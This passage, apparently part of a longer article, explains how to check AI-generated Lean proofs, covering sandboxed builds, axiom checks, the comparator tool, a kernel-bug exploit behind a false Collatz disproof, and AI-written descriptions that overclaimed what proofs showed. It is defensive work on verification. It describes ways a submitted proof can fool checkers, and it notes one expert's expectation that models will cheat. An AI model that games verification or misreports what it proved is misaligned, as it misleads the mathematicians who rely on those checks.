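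The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is mainly about whether the Lean proof matches the written one. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish between finding a Lean proof of a theorem whose statement has already been correctly translated and translating a whole text, including its proofs, without changing its meaning. They prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops), which no program can solve. Their result rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still agree on what a particular theorem means.

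### Compiling the code safely

Compiling a Lean project runs the elaborator and the kernel on it. According to the Lean Language Reference, a build without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the blue check marks in the editor. Such a build rules out an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and unintentional mistakes in tactics.

Compiling a large proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

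Buzzard made his first attempt in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. A sandbox also protects the tools needed for later checks, which a malicious build could alter.

Large projects are becoming common because AI has made formal proofs cheap to produce. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, starts from an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as much work, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have required

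166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

OpenAI needed 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a much smaller factor would leave an enormous gap. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers doesn't scale to very large developments, such as one project with more than 50 million lines and proposed libraries of over a billion.

Lean code that compiled last year may not compile today. *The Footprint Moved*, an article on the AI-written site Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, although nothing was wrong with their mathematics. Lean projects can avoid this problem by specifying the version they need, but a reader who builds an old project with its old version also gets the old kernel, including any bugs that Lean's developers have since fixed. The exported proof therefore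 still needs checking with a current kernel.

### Checking the axioms

The next step is to run `#print axioms` on the main theorem. This check alone would have caught Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

An unexpected axiom can have an innocent cause. Artificial Wasteland found that eight of its theorems had begun to list `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's three standard axioms, although it had stated on their pages that they would not. The theorems were still valid. Lean 4.36.0 had used a different proof of a background fact from its library, and that proof relied on the axiom. The article also warns that the axiom list printed by `lake check` covers everything in the export, including Lean's basic library. The list therefore cannot show which axioms a particular theorem uses.

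Buzzard's third question covers more than axioms, because Lean is flexible enough to let someone disguise what a file proves. A metaprogram can change notation or even replace the `theorem` command, so that familiar-looking text adds something different to the environment. It can also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. `lean4checker` catches theorems added this way by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. But it relies on the format of the compiled files, which an attacker can falsify, and it doesn't compare the theorem with what the reader expected. For proofs from untrusted sources, the Lean Language Reference recommends comparator.

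### What comparator does

The reader begins by writing a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof as `sorry`. For a claimed disproof of Collatz, it could contain this:

```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_false :
    ∃ n, 0 < n ∧ ∀ k, Nat.repeat step k n ≠ 1 := sorry
```

The person or AI model claiming the result supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The reader also lists the permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones.

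Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's instructions as of July, describes the process:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares the two statements and every definition they depend on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for this, through other kernels too.

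The comparison in step 3 includes definitions that the theorem uses only indirectly. Suppose a solution changed `3 * n + 1` to `3 * n + 3` in the definition of `step`. The theorem would look the same but would be true, since the sequence from 3 runs 3, 12, 6, 3 and repeats without reaching 1. Comparator would reject the solution because its `step` differs from the one in the challenge.

Comparator works from the exported data rather than loading the solution's compiled files, because Lean copies such files straight into memory, where a malicious one could do damage. A metaprogram in the solution can still run during the build, but it cannot reach the later checks unless it escapes the sandbox.

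A positive verdict is reliable only if the reader controls the challenge and everything it imports, and has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, where it could have altered the challenge. The sandbox and comparator itself must also work correctly. In a Lean community discussion about claimed proofs of open problems, one participant suggested publishing challenge files that import nothing beyond mathlib, which would give everyone the same clear target.

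Comparator also lets a challenge leave a definition for the solver to fill in, but that definition needs a separate check. Suppose a challenge requires a proposition called `answer` and a proof that Collatz holds exactly when `answer` does. The challenge's author wants `answer` to be either `True` or `False`, but a solver can define it as the Collatz conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. The guidance on Reservoir is therefore to have another verifier, possibly a person, look at any definition supplied this way.

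In July, comparator could use Lean's kernel and nanoda. The current command, `lake comparator --paranoid`, also uses lean4lean and two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof of its consistency. Con-ron is a Rust version that avoids Lean's compiler and runtime. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Breitner recounts that people rushed to check it with con-leche.

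### Running the Collatz repository through the checks

Kumar's proof would have done well on this list in July. Openwall reports that `#print axioms` listed no axioms at all for the exploit.

| Check | With the versions of 25 July | With current versions |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | correct | correct |
| Compilation | succeeds | fails, because the kernel rejects the data type |
| Axioms | nothing suspicious | the proof does not get this far |
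| Comparator with Lean's kernel | could be fooled | rejects the proof |
| nanoda | rejects the proof, but a week-old copy accepts it | rejects the proof |

The false disproof normally fails to compile today. It would compile only if a reader built the repository with the Lean version it was written for, and the reader would then need a current external kernel to detect the error.

A reader in July could also have become suspicious without knowing about either bug. The code used `addDecl` to send a declaration directly to the kernel, and there is little reason to do that in a proof about the Collatz conjecture. Searching for the usual cheats would not have revealed the exploit, because it used none of the functions that skip the kernel's checks. In the February thread where Lezeau corrected the "Green's Problem" claim, Adomas Baliuka had warned that banning words like `sorry` is much weaker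 protection than trusting nothing in the submitted code.

The lack of a mathematical argument was another clue. A reader could have asked whether the proof relied on a second loop, an endlessly growing sequence or a contradiction, and which facts about the sequences it used. A reader could also have asked for the number that never reaches 1, because the axiom list was empty and existence proofs that avoid classical axioms normally provide a way to compute the object.

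The simplest test would have been to try the same method on a different theorem. If it also proved that the Collatz conjecture is true, or that 2 = 5, the fault had to be in Lean or in how someone was using it. A participant in a 2023 Lean community thread imagined a dishonest scientist hiding a kernel trick inside an impressive automatic tactic, and noted that others who used the tactic might expose the trick when it proved false statements. The participant also wrote that Lean's approval of a proof from someone you don't trust "doesn't mean much" without an external checker.

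These clues are easiest to find in a short proof. In a project of 13 million lines, a direct call to the kernel could be hard to notice among many legitimate ones, and an attacker could mix the exploit with real mathematics to make the exploit difficult to try on another theorem.

### Hales on Lean's reliability

Even if every kernel works correctly, a proof can be no more reliable than Lean's logic. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres and led the project to formalize his proof, addresses this in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. To reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory, he cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some very large infinite sets added.

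Bresolin and Mamino prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) that any statement in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them, is provable in Lean's theory exactly when it is provable in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The Collatz conjecture can be stated in this language, so a valid Lean disproof would mean it can also be disproved in that set theory. A mathematician who accepts those cardinals would have no special reason to distrust the disproof.

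Hales also notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines of proof scripts, whereas Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines in 11 days. People who spent years writing a formal proof by hand had to understand it in detail, but nobody has to understand the 13 million lines that well.

Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么?* ("What is Tao 'afraid' of?", 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, discusses the summer's soundness bugs, including the false Collatz proof, as evidence that computer checking is fallible. It describes Hales and Tao as worried most about whether people will still understand why proofs work and be able to trust the whole chain of checking. Better kernels address only part of that worry, because they can make the verdict more reliable but don't explain the proof.

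### The bet on undiscovered flaws

Max and Thomas's bet is partly about whether experts can still find a flaw within 48 hours once a proof has passed comparator. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

Max, who has about eight years of experience with formal methods, expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean and expects this training to produce models that cheat. He also thinks no system is completely secure, and gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in computer memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory cells.

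Thomas is counting on experts to catch an exploit by inspecting a suspicious proof. The exported file cannot run code, so they can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every expression with their own metaprograms. An exploit would have to look normal under all of these tests, and the functions it needs tend to stand out. Thomas worries more about an exploit hidden in a huge amount of code, and he admits that his analysis barely covers errors in the trusted statement.

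A wrong definition is probably Max's best chance of winning, because Thomas's tests are well suited to finding malformed expressions, and a wrong definition can be well formed. For example, an error in the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's classification could easily take more than 48 hours to find. Max and Thomas both think mathematicians should be as suspicious of new formal definitions as they would be of new axioms.

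### Which failures are more common?

On the available evidence, problems with statements are much more common than exploits of kernel bugs. Buzzard counted 38 mismatches among 290 results. The article on Artificial Wasteland reports that 13 descriptions on the site claimed more than its 26 Lean files proved, and lists 20 more for later correction. All six kernel checks accepted all 26 files. Most of the known false proofs that relied on kernel bugs came from people who were looking for such bugs.

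Neither count measures how often an AI model proves the wrong theorem and presents it as the right one. OpenAI never claimed that its Lean code always covered the main result, and the errors on Artificial Wasteland were in the site's prose, which AI agents themselves reviewed. Problems with a theorem's statement are also easier to find than kernel exploits, since a reader can compare the theorem with its description without discovering a new bug in Lean. Some kernel exploits may have gone unnoticed.

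OpenAI's three retractions are weak evidence in Lean's favour. All three papers lacked Lean code and were withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake formal checking is good at catching. But about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so even if the code made no difference, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six. The chance would be higher if one error affected all three.

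Running all 290 of OpenAI's formal proofs through several current kernels would give a better comparison. If this turned up no exploits, and the kernels would have caught any that were there, a standard statistical rule would put the likely upper limit on the exploit rate for such proofs at 3/290, or about 1 percent, far below the 13 percent with mismatched statements. That limit would be little help in estimating the risk from someone who, like Kumar, had a proof built specifically to get past the kernels.
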